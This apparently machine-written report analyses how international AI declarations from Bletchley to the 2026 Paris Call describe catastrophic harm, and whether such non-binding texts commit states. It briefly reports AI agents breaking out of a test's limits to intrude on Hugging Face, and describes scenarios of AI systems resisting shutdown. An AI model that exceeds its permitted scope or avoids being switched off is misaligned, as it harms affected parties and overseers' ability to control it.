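# Catastrophic-harm language in international AI declarations from Bletchley to Paris

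## The AI summits and the texts they produced

Since November 2023, governments have issued joint declarations on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). These declarations state shared views or intentions but don't have the legal force of a treaty. Most came out of a series of international summits that began at Bletchley Park, an English country house. Two more declarations followed in the autumn of 2026, outside the summit series.

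The declarations differ in how they describe the worst that AI could do. At Bletchley, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Six months later, ministers in Seoul wrote of "severe risks". Neither phrase appears in the statement from the Paris summit of February 2025. The Paris Call of November 2026 refers to "loss of control", a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. To judge whether the language weakened, readers first need to know which texts exist and who supported each one.

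### What "frontier AI" means

The systems at issue are mostly what officials call frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry, while a narrow model does a single job, such as predicting the shape of a protein.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The definition also includes narrow systems that could cause harm and have capabilities at that same level, so a specialised biology model could qualify. It does not list models or set a threshold for computing power, so the systems it covers change as AI advances. A model that led the field in November 2023 is far behind in December 2026, and "frontier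 AI" now refers to much more capable systems.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, an earlier 2023 paper on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines frontier AI as highly capable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The Bletchley definition depends instead on how a general-purpose model compares with its rivals, so a leading model that plainly could not do serious damage would count as frontier AI under the Bletchley definition but not under the paper's. AI companies followed the Bletchley approach in May 2024, when a footnote to their voluntary pledges in Seoul defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The governments' texts from Seoul, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models and the Paris Call contain no definition, so the Bletchley wording is the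 natural place to look for one.

### Why the summits began

The same 2023 paper gives three reasons why such models are hard to regulate: dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a deployed model, and nobody can easily stop its capabilities from spreading. A national regulator has trouble handling these problems alone, and the governments at Bletchley agreed that many AI risks are international by nature.

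A fuller account of the motives comes from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a 2025 commentary for the British defence and security think tank. Models were becoming more capable, he writes, and might in time lower the barriers to cyberattacks and biological weapons, or become hard to control as they grew more autonomous. The United Nations, the OECD and the G20 were already working on the wider social questions. In his view Bletchley stood apart because it took seriously, at least implicitly, that the leading companies might succeed in building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. He lists three ambitions for the series:

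- to put the science of frontier risk on a firmer footing, which led to the International AI Safety Report
- to give companies a place to present and improve their safety frameworks
- to build cooperation on risks that cross borders.

Ó hÉigeartaigh counts himself part of the AI safety community and wrote in disappointment after the Paris summit, so he has some reason to remember Bletchley fondly. But the British hosts gave a similar, if flatter, account of its purpose at the time. The *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) states that the United Kingdom convened the meeting to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI.

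The Bletchley summit was limited to 100 people representing 30 countries, according to Laura Caroli's *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS. South Korea and the United Kingdom then co-chaired a meeting in Seoul in May 2024, where leaders agreed one set of texts and ministers another. AI companies also made voluntary pledges there, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

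France changed the character of the series with its AI Action Summit in February 2025, which, by Caroli's account, was built around innovation and investment, culture, the environment and wider access to AI. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended. India hosted the next summit in New Delhi a year later.

The texts of autumn 2026 have a different origin. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that use software tools and carry out long chains of steps towards a goal) went beyond the limits OpenAI had set for an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), a Turkish-language article, treats this as one of the events that sped up the debate about oversight. Finland and Norway led the response, launching the one-page Call for Control of Frontier AI Models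 on 21 September during the UN General Assembly in New York. The Paris Call came seven weeks later. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026) reports that about 50 people took part in the Paris talks in person or online, including heads of government, researchers and the leaders of large AI laboratories.

### The texts from 2023 to 2026

| Text | Date | Authors | Endorsers |
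|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | Governments | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 |
| Seoul Declaration, with the Seoul Statement of Intent as its annex | 21 May 2024 | Leaders | 10 countries and the EU |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | Companies | Given below, with the pledges |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | Ministers | 27 countries and the EU |
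| Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI (the 2025 Paris statement) | 11 February 2025 | Governments and regional bodies | 61 countries and regional blocs |
| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | Governments | Given below, with its wording |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September 2026 | Leaders and foreign ministers | 20 countries and the European Commission president at launch; 26 countries by 25 September |
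| Paris Call for AI safety and security (the 2026 Paris Call) | 9 November 2026 | Leaders and companies | 9 states and 9 companies as of 10 November |

The last column should be read with care. Caroli counts 29 signatories at Bletchley and 11 at Seoul, but her Seoul figure covers only the leaders' text and so overstates the fall in support over those six months. The ministers' text of the following day, which appears alongside the leaders' text in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), is a better match for Bletchley. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, all but Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the ministers' text, as did Mexico and New Zealand, which had not signed at Bletchley.

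Lists of signatories also grow after the signing day. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported 58 countries on the day of the 2025 Paris statement. Caroli's later figure of 61 includes regional blocs, so late signatures may explain only part of the difference. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the signatories at launch and invites leaders of other countries to add their names. France did so two days later. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed at launch, but her signature did not commit individual EU members. Perspektif points out that Italy and Poland were not among the supporters.

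The Paris Call changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, has six states, ten companies and four civil society signatories, with a note that the list was still open. The Dutch government's list of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, bringing the states to nine, but drops the Japanese company Sakana AI and the civil society signatories. The wording also differs, as the French and Dutch copies include "verification" in a list of urgent priorities and the Canadian copy does not. A quotation from the Paris Call should therefore come with the name of the government that published the copy.

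Totals also do not show who is absent. The United States and China both took part at Bletchley, but neither appears among the supporters of the Call for Control in September 2026 or among the states on the Dutch list for the Paris Call. The American companies Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did sign the Paris Call.

### Two different Paris texts

Two texts in the table are named after Paris and are easily confused. The 2025 Paris statement came out of the AI Action Summit and deals mainly with access to AI, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation. The 2026 Paris Call is about the safety and security of frontier models, and companies signed it alongside governments. Of the two, China is listed as a signatory only to the 2025 statement, and the United Kingdom only to the 2026 Call.

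The titles add to the confusion. The French presidency published the 2026 text as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). A day later, the Dutch government published the same document as a declaration, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). "The Paris declaration" could therefore mean either Paris text unless the year is given. The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) covered a French declaration on AI and children, separate from both, on 10 November 2026, the day after leaders signed the Paris Call.

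### How a summit text is made

The host government writes a draft, officials from the other delegations negotiate over it, and each delegation then decides whether to sign. Outsiders saw more of this process than usual in February 2025, because the Paris organisers' draft leaked. In his commentary for RUSI, Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls that people were talking about the draft on the summit's first morning, and says he found it vague, with almost nothing of the Bletchley aims. Later that day, The Times reported that the United States had set conditions for the text. It was not to mention existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster), AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The United States did not sign. The conditions come from a newspaper report about private talks, and readers cannot determine from the published statement alone what any delegation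 asked for.

A host begins to influence a summit well before the drafting, by choosing its name, themes and guests. Hadrien Pouget of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, argued in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (2024), more than six months before the Paris summit, that it could move the global conversation away from the one Britain had started, provided that France first sharpened its own vision. Caroli, in her analysis for CSIS, judges that the large number of countries in Paris made consensus much harder to reach, though it served France's aim of attracting investment.

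A leader who endorses a text after publication has a simpler choice, because the wording is no longer negotiable. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year after the summit, and France and other countries added their names to the Call for Control after its launch. Their signatures show that they could accept the text as it stood, but give little evidence of what they would have written themselves.

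### Civil uses only

The declarations cover only civil uses of AI. The 2025 Paris statement has a footnote stating this limit, while the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul texts, the Call for Control and the Paris Call have no provision on how armed forces may use AI. The declarations mention weapons only as something a model might help an attacker build. At Seoul, ministers discussed how AI could help non-state actors who seek chemical or biological weapons, and the Paris Call discusses misuse in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) domains.

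The Call for Control comes closest to addressing military AI. Perspektif reports that Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, spoke in an interview about the danger of AI-guided weapons in lethal attacks. The Call itself contains only a general line that AI must be developed and used in accordance with international law. None of the texts in this series includes commitments on autonomous weapons.

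### The next summit

After Paris, the future of the summits was in some doubt. European officials told CSIS that they were considering a request to hold no more of them and to rely on existing international bodies. The New Delhi summit still went ahead, and Swissinfo reported in July 2026 that Switzerland will host the next one in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 (*Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026). The Swiss government has since set out the broad outline of the event (Swissinfo, *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*, 2026). If the Geneva meeting ends in a declaration, Switzerland will write the first draft.

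## How to tell what a declaration commits states to

To work out what a declaration commits states to, a reader can check whether the text is a treaty, then whether any statement in it could bind a state on its own, and then how strong the political promise is, judging by the verbs and qualifiers. The AI declarations fail both legal tests, so the third check matters most. The legal tests still show what governments would have had to write to bind themselves.

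### Is the text a treaty?

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written international agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". A declaration, a communiqué or a set of minutes can therefore be a treaty. Summit texts are all written and all record some kind of agreement, so the difficulty is in determining whether the states meant international law to govern them.

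The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, has faced that problem with documents much less formal than a treaty. One was a joint communiqué in the *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf Case* (1978). Greece and Turkey disagreed over rights to the Aegean seabed, where Turkey had licensed oil exploration. Their prime ministers met in Brussels in May 1975 and gave the communiqué straight to the press, without signing or initialling it. It recorded that they had "decided" that the Court should resolve the dispute. A year later Greece brought the case alone, relying on the communiqué and arguing that "decided" was a word of commitment. Turkey replied that a joint communiqué does not amount to an agreement under international law.

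The judges knew of no rule that prevents a joint communiqué from being an international agreement, so they considered its terms and the circumstances in which the leaders had drawn it up, rather than its form alone. Both counted against Greece. Before the meeting, Turkey had offered only to go to court jointly, after negotiations and under a special agreement defining the dispute. The communiqué also brought forward a meeting of experts, which would have been odd if the leaders had just accepted the Court's authority without conditions. Even Greek diplomats later described a special agreement as necessary. The Court found, by 12 votes to 2, that it had no jurisdiction. It expressly left open what other effects the communiqué might have, so the case doesn't establish that communiqués are never binding.

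The International Court of Justice reached the opposite result in *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994). In December 1990 the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia signed minutes of their talks about disputed islands and a sea boundary. They reaffirmed earlier agreements, gave the Saudi king until May 1991 to mediate, and provided that the parties could then go to the Court. When Qatar did so, Bahrain argued that the minutes were a simple record of negotiations. Its foreign minister said he had never thought he was signing a legally binding agreement, and that he could not have done so under Bahrain's constitution.

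The Court held that his intentions did not matter, because the minutes he had signed "enumerate the commitments to which the Parties have consented" rather than only summarising a discussion. Qatar had waited six months before applying to register the minutes with the United Nations, but the Court held that late registration did not affect their validity either. Fifteen of the sixteen judges agreed that the minutes were an international agreement.

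The Doha minutes were signed and the Brussels communiqué was not, but the judges in both cases gave more weight to what the governments had agreed. In Doha, the ministers had settled a dated procedure that added to earlier letters both sides already accepted as binding. In Brussels, the prime ministers had left for later talks the terms on which they would go to court.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* is much closer to the Brussels communiqué. It ends with a list of "the countries represented" and has no signature block, no provision for ratification and no date of entry into force. It could still be binding without these if the governments had written down definite obligations, but they did not. A host's label has no more legal weight than a title, so the UK Government (2023) press release calling the text a "world-first agreement" does not change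 its status.

The vocabulary also suggests that the Bletchley Declaration is not legally binding. *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions* (Hill, 2024), by a treaty lawyer and consultant to the British foreign ministry, pairs treaty words with safer substitutes for officials who want to avoid making a treaty by accident. "Shall" becomes "will", "agree" becomes "decide" or "accept", "parties" become "participants" and "obligations" become "commitments". *Engelsk traktat- og MOU-terminologi* contains a list from a treaty-law textbook (Aust, 2013) with nearly the same pairs. None of the treaty words in these examples appears in the body of the Bletchley text. Hill also shows how drafters can add a sentence stating that a document is not legally binding. The Bletchley text has no such sentence, so readers have to infer its lack of legal force from other evidence.

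That inference is usually safe, but it can be contested. The article *Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements* accepts that mere statements of intention or common purpose suggest that states did not mean to be bound. It adds that the test is hard to apply when governments write in general terms but still want others to take them seriously. For this reason, lawyers disagreed about whether the Yalta and Potsdam agreements of the Second World War were binding.

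In May 2026, the drafting committee of the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, agreed on a provisional definition of a non-legally binding international agreement. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, explains that the definition covers a written agreement which "as such" creates no rights or obligations and has no other binding effect under international law. The committee left the details of how to tell such an agreement from a treaty for later, so for now the Court's two questions, about terms and circumstances, remain the best guide.

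### Could a statement bind a state on its own?

A government can also bind itself by making a public promise, without any agreement. The International Court of Justice (1974) reached that conclusion in New Zealand's case against France over atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. During 1974, French officials repeatedly announced that the year's atmospheric tests would be the last. The French embassy in Wellington wrote in June that this would be so "in the normal course of events". New Zealand was not satisfied, because it saw those words as an escape clause. In July the French president told a press conference, without the qualification, that the current round would be the last. In October the defence minister ruled out atmospheric tests in 1975 and, when the missing qualification came up, confirmed that he had left it out.

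The judges read the French statements as a whole and held that France had bound itself. They reasoned that a public statement made with an intention to be bound is binding, even if no other state accepts it or gives anything in return. But they added that a court should read a statement restrictively when it limits the freedom of action of the state making it. They found, by nine votes to six, that New Zealand's claim no longer had an object because France had already undertaken to stop.

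The International Law Commission's *Unilateral Acts of States* (2006) turned this ruling and others into ten guiding principles. Four matter most here:

- A declaration can create obligations if a state makes it publicly and shows a will to be bound.
- Its effect depends on its content, the circumstances and the reactions of other states.
- It must come from someone with authority, such as a head of state, a head of government or a foreign minister.
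- It creates obligations only if its terms are "clear and specific", and any doubt about their scope counts in favour of a narrow reading.

The principles concern statements by a single state, while a summit declaration is a joint text. Even if each endorsement counted as a separate public statement by the endorsing state, the summit texts are not clear enough to bind it and do not show a will to be bound. Authority would be a small obstacle, since heads of government endorsed several of the AI texts and the Commission accepts that other ministers may bind a state within their own fields.

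France had promised to stop one identifiable activity under its own control, and anyone with the right instruments could detect a breach. At Bletchley, governments resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation without saying how much would be enough. The judges also relied on the fact that France's later statements dropped the qualifier "in the normal course of events", whereas the Bletchley governments' agreement to act is still qualified by "as appropriate".

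A prime minister's public promise that her country would license no new frontier model before a stated date would come much closer to the French case. The Bletchley text contains nothing similar. Even outside AI, the Court does not readily find such obligations. The Commission's commentary cites two 1986 judgments in which the Court could not infer a legal undertaking from a government's declarations.

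### How strong is the political promise?

Once the legal questions are settled, the operative verb is the best evidence of what governments were willing to promise. The table ranks the common verbs from weakest to strongest.

| Verb | What the signatories do | Example from Bletchley |
|---|---|---|
| Note | Register a fact or concern | Cooperation on codes of conduct is relevant, "where appropriate" |
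| Encourage | Ask someone to act | "All relevant actors" should be open about how they plan to handle harmful capabilities |
| Affirm | Adopt a position as their own | Developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety |
| Resolve | State an intention to act themselves | Governments will "intensify and sustain" cooperation on frontier AI |
| Commit | Pledge to act themselves | None |

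This order reflects how much of the signatories' own future conduct each verb covers; no court or treaty fixes it. Ranking "affirm" above "encourage" is debatable, because "encourage" refers to an action someone might take, while "affirm" may refer to no action at all. "Affirm" ranks higher here because a government that affirms a principle would have to contradict itself to abandon it, whereas a government that has encouraged a company to act loses little if the company refuses.

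"Resolve" and "commit" differ less. Both describe what the signatories themselves will do, but a state that "commits" to something also invites others to rely on its promise. Using "commit" does not make a political promise legally binding. In Hill's list, "commitments" is the word officials should use when they want to avoid "obligations", so drafters who fill a text with commitments may be taking care to keep it non-binding.

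A strong verb can introduce a weak action, so the verb alone can mislead. A commitment to "resolve to continue research" requires nothing new from a government that already funds research. Other sentences put several qualifying phrases before the action. At Bletchley, governments recognised that countries "should consider the importance of" a regulatory approach that is proportionate and favours innovation. A country could do that without adopting such an approach.

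Qualifiers weaken a promise further by leaving choices to the signatory. "As appropriate" usually leaves open whether to act at all. "Based on national circumstances" allows countries to act differently, which makes it hard to say that any of them has done too little. "Through existing international fora and other relevant initiatives" concerns only the channel, and "other relevant initiatives" is broad enough to cover almost any channel. The Bletchley text uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times in total and "national circumstances" twice.

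A qualifier weakens a promise just as much when there is a good reason for it. Some qualifiers are reasonable. Twenty-eight countries with different legal systems could hardly have promised identical laws, and in 2023 nobody knew which measures would be useful.

### Sorting the Bletchley undertakings

Applied to Bletchley, the method gives the following result. The "None" entries in the qualifier column leave aside phrases about the channel.

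| Action | Verb | Who is to act | Qualifier | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work together for safe and trustworthy AI | Resolve | Signatories | None | None |
| Intensify and sustain cooperation on frontier AI risks, and bring in more countries | Resolve | Signatories | None | None |
| Identify and understand those risks | Resolve | Signatories | None | None |
| Act on those risks | Resolve | Signatories | "as appropriate" | None |
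| Support an international network of safety research | Resolve | Signatories | None | None |
| Keep up a global dialogue and continue safety research | Resolve | Signatories | None | None |
| Build national policies based on risk | Agenda "will focus on" | Each signatory | Approaches "may differ based on national circumstances" | None |
| Ensure the safety of powerful systems, including through testing | Affirm | Developers | None | None |
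| Be open about plans to measure and reduce harmful capabilities | Encourage | "All relevant actors" | "context-appropriate" | None |
| Meet again | Look forward to | Signatories | None | 2024 |

The phrase "identify, understand and as appropriate act" shows why it helps to read a commitment verb by verb. The qualifier "as appropriate" applies only to "act". Governments resolved without reservation to identify and understand the risks of frontier AI, but to act on them only where they thought it appropriate. They named no body to decide when action was appropriate and set no threshold that would require it.

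Readers can test each undertaking by asking what a government would have to do to break it. The promise to intensify cooperation would be hard to break, because the text gives no baseline and a few extra meetings might be enough to keep it. The promise to act is even harder to break, since a government can always reply that action was not yet appropriate. The promise to support a research network is easier to check, because outsiders can see whether the network exists and who takes part, although "support" could mean anything from funding to a speech in its favour.

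Most of the Bletchley Declaration's concrete safety measures are in the part about developers, so its references to testing commit the signatories to less than a reader might assume. Governments affirmed that developers of unusually powerful systems have a duty to ensure safety, and they mentioned safety testing and evaluations, but no company endorsed the declaration. Governments did not resolve to require such tests by law. The closest they came was an agenda item on national policies that includes "appropriate evaluation metrics" and "tools for safety testing".

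The declaration's only date appears in its weakest wording, where governments "look forward to" meeting again in 2024, which expresses an expectation. The warning of catastrophic harm contains no commitment. A declaration can pair a frightening warning with a modest promise, so readers should judge the two separately. Finding out whether governments kept their promises requires evidence from outside the text.

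### What a non-binding text can still change

Governments argue over the wording of these texts even though no court would enforce them, which suggests they expect the wording to have some effect. One effect is to give officials an agenda to prepare for the next meeting. Governments at Bletchley listed what their work on frontier AI would focus on, and by the first day, according to the UK Government, they had confirmed who would host the next summit.

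A declaration can also supply wording for a later treaty. For example, governments used the Inter-American Declaration on human rights to reach consensus on basic principles before anyone could propose a binding treaty, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2000) account of Professor Shelton's research. Once many states have accepted a phrase, a negotiator who wants to remove it has to explain why.

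Occasionally a statement leads to new law much faster. In 1945 President Truman claimed rights for the United States over the continental shelf off its coast. Many other states made similar claims instead of objecting, and the idea entered a treaty in 1958. The International Law Commission describes Truman's proclamation as the point of departure for a new rule of international law. It is a poor precedent for AI because Truman claimed something valuable that other coastal states also wanted, while the most demanding rules for frontier AI would restrain the countries and companies that adopted them.

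Legal effects can also arise indirectly. Fife notes that some members of the drafting committee pointed to the use of non-binding agreements in interpreting treaties. If governments conclude an AI treaty and later issue declarations about it, those declarations could influence how a court interprets the treaty.

Scholars disagree about how far texts of this kind, often called soft law, change what states do. Guzman and Meyer's *International Soft Law* offers four explanations of why states use them. In the simplest, states face a coordination problem, where everyone gains from choosing the same option and nobody has a reason to cheat afterwards. A published text produces compliance just by giving them an obvious option to settle on. A shared definition of frontier AI might work this way. But Guzman and Meyer call this the least significant of their four explanations, and the harder problems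 in AI are not coordination problems of this kind. A country that slows its own developers may fear that a rival will carry on, and agreed wording does nothing to remove that fear.

Reciprocity might help with compliance. In a reciprocal arrangement, each state keeps its promise partly because others will stop keeping theirs if it doesn't. According to the Carnegie Endowment account, states used reciprocity to support compliance in arms control and finance agreements, while the agreements on the environment and human rights had no such mechanism. In the Bletchley text, no government's undertaking depends on what another government does, and there is no procedure for checking compliance.

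The remaining incentive to comply is reputation. A government that breaks a public promise gives critics at home and partners abroad something to quote. The damage depends heavily on the wording, though, because a missed deadline is easy to point to, while a failure to act "as appropriate" is hard to establish. Domestic politics may not add much pressure either. The UK Parliament guide to procedure describes non-treaty instruments as political commitments that can still be significant, including financially. British ministers need not notify Parliament of them, and members have no established way to debate them. Governments can therefore agree such texts quickly, but with little of the scrutiny that might later push them to keep their promises.

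*Soft law in the Paris Climate Agreement* makes the clearest case against soft law. It argues that when states seriously want to change behaviour, as with the ozone layer, world trade and arms control, they have tended to regard treaties with hard obligations as more likely to work. The article's reasons are that hard, precise obligations tend to come with effective ways of checking compliance, and that treaties usually have to pass through domestic constitutional processes that soft texts avoid. The argument is persuasive, but it may overstate the effect of legal form. States tend to accept hard obligations when they already intend to act, so that intention may explain some of the better record of treaties. The article also notes that soft commitments may change behaviour over time in ways that a narrow focus on legal compliance misses.

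The distinction behind that concession, between compliance and effectiveness, matters when judging the AI texts by results. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* defines compliance as conduct that meets the required standard, while a law is effective only if the state would have behaved differently without it. Either can occur without the other. A government that was already paying for AI safety research complied with the Bletchley promise to "continue research" without changing anything. Another government might promise to hire 100 safety testers and hire only 60, when it would have hired 20 without the promise. It would have broken its promise, but the promise would still have led it to hire 40 more testers.

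## Reading Bletchley's "serious, even catastrophic, harm"

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* states in a single sentence that the "most significant capabilities" of frontier AI models have the potential to cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intends it. Readers measure the later declarations against this sentence, so the meaning of each phrase matters.

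### The four phrases

"There is potential for" means that something can happen, but doesn't indicate how likely it is. The phrase could describe a one-in-three chance or one in a million. British officials had more exact language available. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), a paper from its science office published a week before the summit, includes a scale on which "remote chance" means 0 to 5% and "highly unlikely" means 10 to 20%. The National Risk Register, the UK's public list of possible emergencies, also uses percentages. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) explains that officials estimate the chance that a reasonable worst case will occur within two years for attacks, or five years for accidents and natural events. Twenty-eight countries could hardly have agreed on a percentage for AI when experts disagreed so widely, so they settled on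 a phrase that both alarmed and sceptical governments could accept.

In "serious, even catastrophic", the word "even" marks catastrophe as the extreme case, so governments accepted that it was possible without presenting it as the typical outcome. They defined neither "serious" nor "catastrophic". The UK government's risk register offers one possible model for a definition. It has five grades of impact, and one of its pages, the Cabinet Office's *Societal* (2023), lists "significant" as the fourth and "catastrophic" as the fifth. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government risk register sets out 89 serious threats to national security*, a catastrophic risk means more than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties or a cost of tens of billions.

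On that scale, an attack that killed 1,500 people and a pandemic that killed millions would both be catastrophic. But the other countries at Bletchley had no reason to adopt a British scale, and the register did not apply it to AI, which it discussed separately, alongside long-running problems such as climate change. Its examples of harm from AI were misinformation and reduced economic competitiveness. A reader therefore can't tell from the word "catastrophic" alone whether governments had thousands of deaths in mind or billions.

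Governments described the harm as "either deliberate or unintentional", accepting that a catastrophe could happen without anyone wanting one. This matters for policy because measures against attackers, such as refusing requests for help with weapons, do little about a system that fails in the hands of a well-meaning owner. The phrase covers almost any harm, so it doesn't narrow the warning. It presumably refers to human intentions, so harm from an AI system that worked against its developers' wishes would count as unintentional because no person had meant it to happen.

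The phrase "the most significant capabilities of these AI models" limits the warning to frontier AI, so it does not cover ordinary software, such as a program that sorts job applications. "Significant" is an odd word here, because a capability can be significant and harmless, such as skill at designing medicines. The phrase also attributes the harm to what models can do and leaves out the people who deploy them. The UK government paper on future risks is more careful, explaining that new risks materialise only if strategies for managing the new capabilities also fail.

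The clause does not make clear whether governments were worried about existing models or later ones, and their definition of frontier AI covers both. Matt Clifford, Britain's lead adviser on the summit, said in The Washington Post's *Global Adversaries and Allies Reach First Agreement on Containing AI Risks* (2023) that the summit was about "next year's models", not long-term risk.

### The sentences around the clause

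Earlier in the same paragraph, governments named two sources of risk, "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to. These match the two kinds of harm in the clause, with misuse leading to deliberate harm and control problems to unintentional harm.

"Issues of control" is vague enough that it could refer to a chatbot that ignores an instruction or to a system that nobody can switch off. The declaration never uses the stronger phrase "loss of control". A day later, the UK government listed misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability as particularly pressing in the chair's summary. The declaration is the better source for what all the governments accepted, because the summary is the host's account of the discussions.

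In the same paragraph, governments also say they are "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about cases where frontier AI might "amplify" risks such as disinformation. The word "amplify" implies that disinformation is an existing problem that AI could make worse. The harm clause that follows doesn't specify which of these areas could produce a catastrophe. Biotechnology is the most obvious candidate. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries by the chairs of the first day's roundtables, records that models such as GPT-4 already made it "slightly easier" for less skilled people to carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons.

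Governments drew only one conclusion directly from the warning. They affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks and of actions to address them" was "especially urgent" because AI was changing fast and investment was accelerating.

The paragraph before it covers privacy, bias, fairness and other everyday problems with AI, and it ends more strongly, with governments affirming "the necessity and urgency of addressing them". Read literally, the declaration calls for urgent action on everyday harms and urgent study of catastrophic ones. One likely reason is that governments already had privacy and discrimination laws to build on, while few had any experience of testing a frontier model. Later in the text, governments resolved to act on frontier risks "as appropriate", but did not connect that promise to the possibility of catastrophe.

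### What the declaration leaves out

The declaration does not mention human extinction or existential risk, and it doesn't say whether the harm it describes could be reversed. The word "dangerous" does not appear either. Three other omissions make the warning hard to use:

- Without a number of deaths or a level of damage, nobody can say whether a particular accident was the kind of event the governments meant.
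- Without a threshold, a regulator cannot tell when a model's capabilities have become "significant" enough to need a response.
- Without a date, the warning cannot turn out to be wrong. A quiet decade would be consistent with it.

These gaps also make the clause easy to misquote. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023), described the declaration as positing that AI "poses catastrophic risk to humanity". That paraphrase removes the word "potential" and adds "humanity", which brings it close to a warning of extinction. By contrast, *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) states only that the United States and China acknowledged the potential for "serious harm".

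### A harm phrase that limits delay

The United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), also a declaration and not a treaty, gives a similar phrase a larger role by making it a condition in a rule. Under Principle 15, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used" to justify putting off cost-effective steps to protect the environment.

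The governments at Bletchley faced a possible serious harm that they did not fully understand, and they treated that uncertainty as a reason for more research. They did not say that regulation should wait for the results, but a government that wanted to wait could quote the declaration to argue that understanding the risks was the urgent task.

An AI version of Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration might have said that where frontier AI threatens serious harm, uncertainty about its capabilities is no reason to postpone affordable safety measures. Under such a rule, critics of a government's inaction would have to show only that the threat was serious, not that a catastrophe was likely.

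Principle 15 still leaves states some discretion, however. They are to apply the precautionary approach only "according to their capabilities", and a government can always argue that a measure isn't cost-effective. The principle doesn't define "serious", and its "shall" rules out one argument for delay without requiring any particular measure. The Rio governments could also build on the Stockholm declaration of 1972, while Bletchley was the first declaration of its kind, so it may be unfair to expect the same precision from it.

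Even so, the roundtable summaries from Bletchley contain stronger language. The summary on misuse calls for "global and decisive action now". The summary on loss of control goes further, suggesting that governments might need greater restrictions on some aspects of frontier AI development, "or potentially even a pause". The UK government published these summaries as chair of the summit, and the participating countries did not endorse them as a joint position.

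### Where the wording came from

In May 2023, six months before the summit, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The British paper on future risks cites this statement when describing the "loud and contentious debate" over existential risk, which the paper defines as a risk of human extinction or societal collapse. It concludes that there was too little evidence to rule out such a threat, but notes that many experts thought it very unlikely.

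They also said that a model would need some control over systems with major effects, such as weapons or financial systems, and the ability to manipulate them despite people's attempts to stop it. They described three ways this could happen: a system might pursue its goals in a harmful way and avoid being switched off, intense competition might leave one company's flawed model in charge of several key systems, or people might come to depend irreversibly on AI that they did not understand. The paper carries a notice that it is not a statement of government policy.

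A second British paper, quoted in the online post *UK Government publishes "Frontier AI"*, warned that loss of control "could be permanent and catastrophic" but acknowledged that the risk was "hypothetical and hotly disputed".

The UK government's scope paper for the summit, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), is closer still to the declaration. It says that harms could be "deliberate or accidental" and that risks could stem from "the most potentially dangerous capabilities of AI". Officials planned to concentrate on misuse and loss of control, and to leave misinformation, bias and mass automation to other international bodies and national governments. The declaration also covers disinformation and has the separate paragraph on everyday harms.

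The clause was nearly complete two weeks before the summit. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported on a draft dated 16 October that Britain had circulated to the other governments. The table compares the passages it quoted with the final text.

| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of harm | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
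| Source of harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
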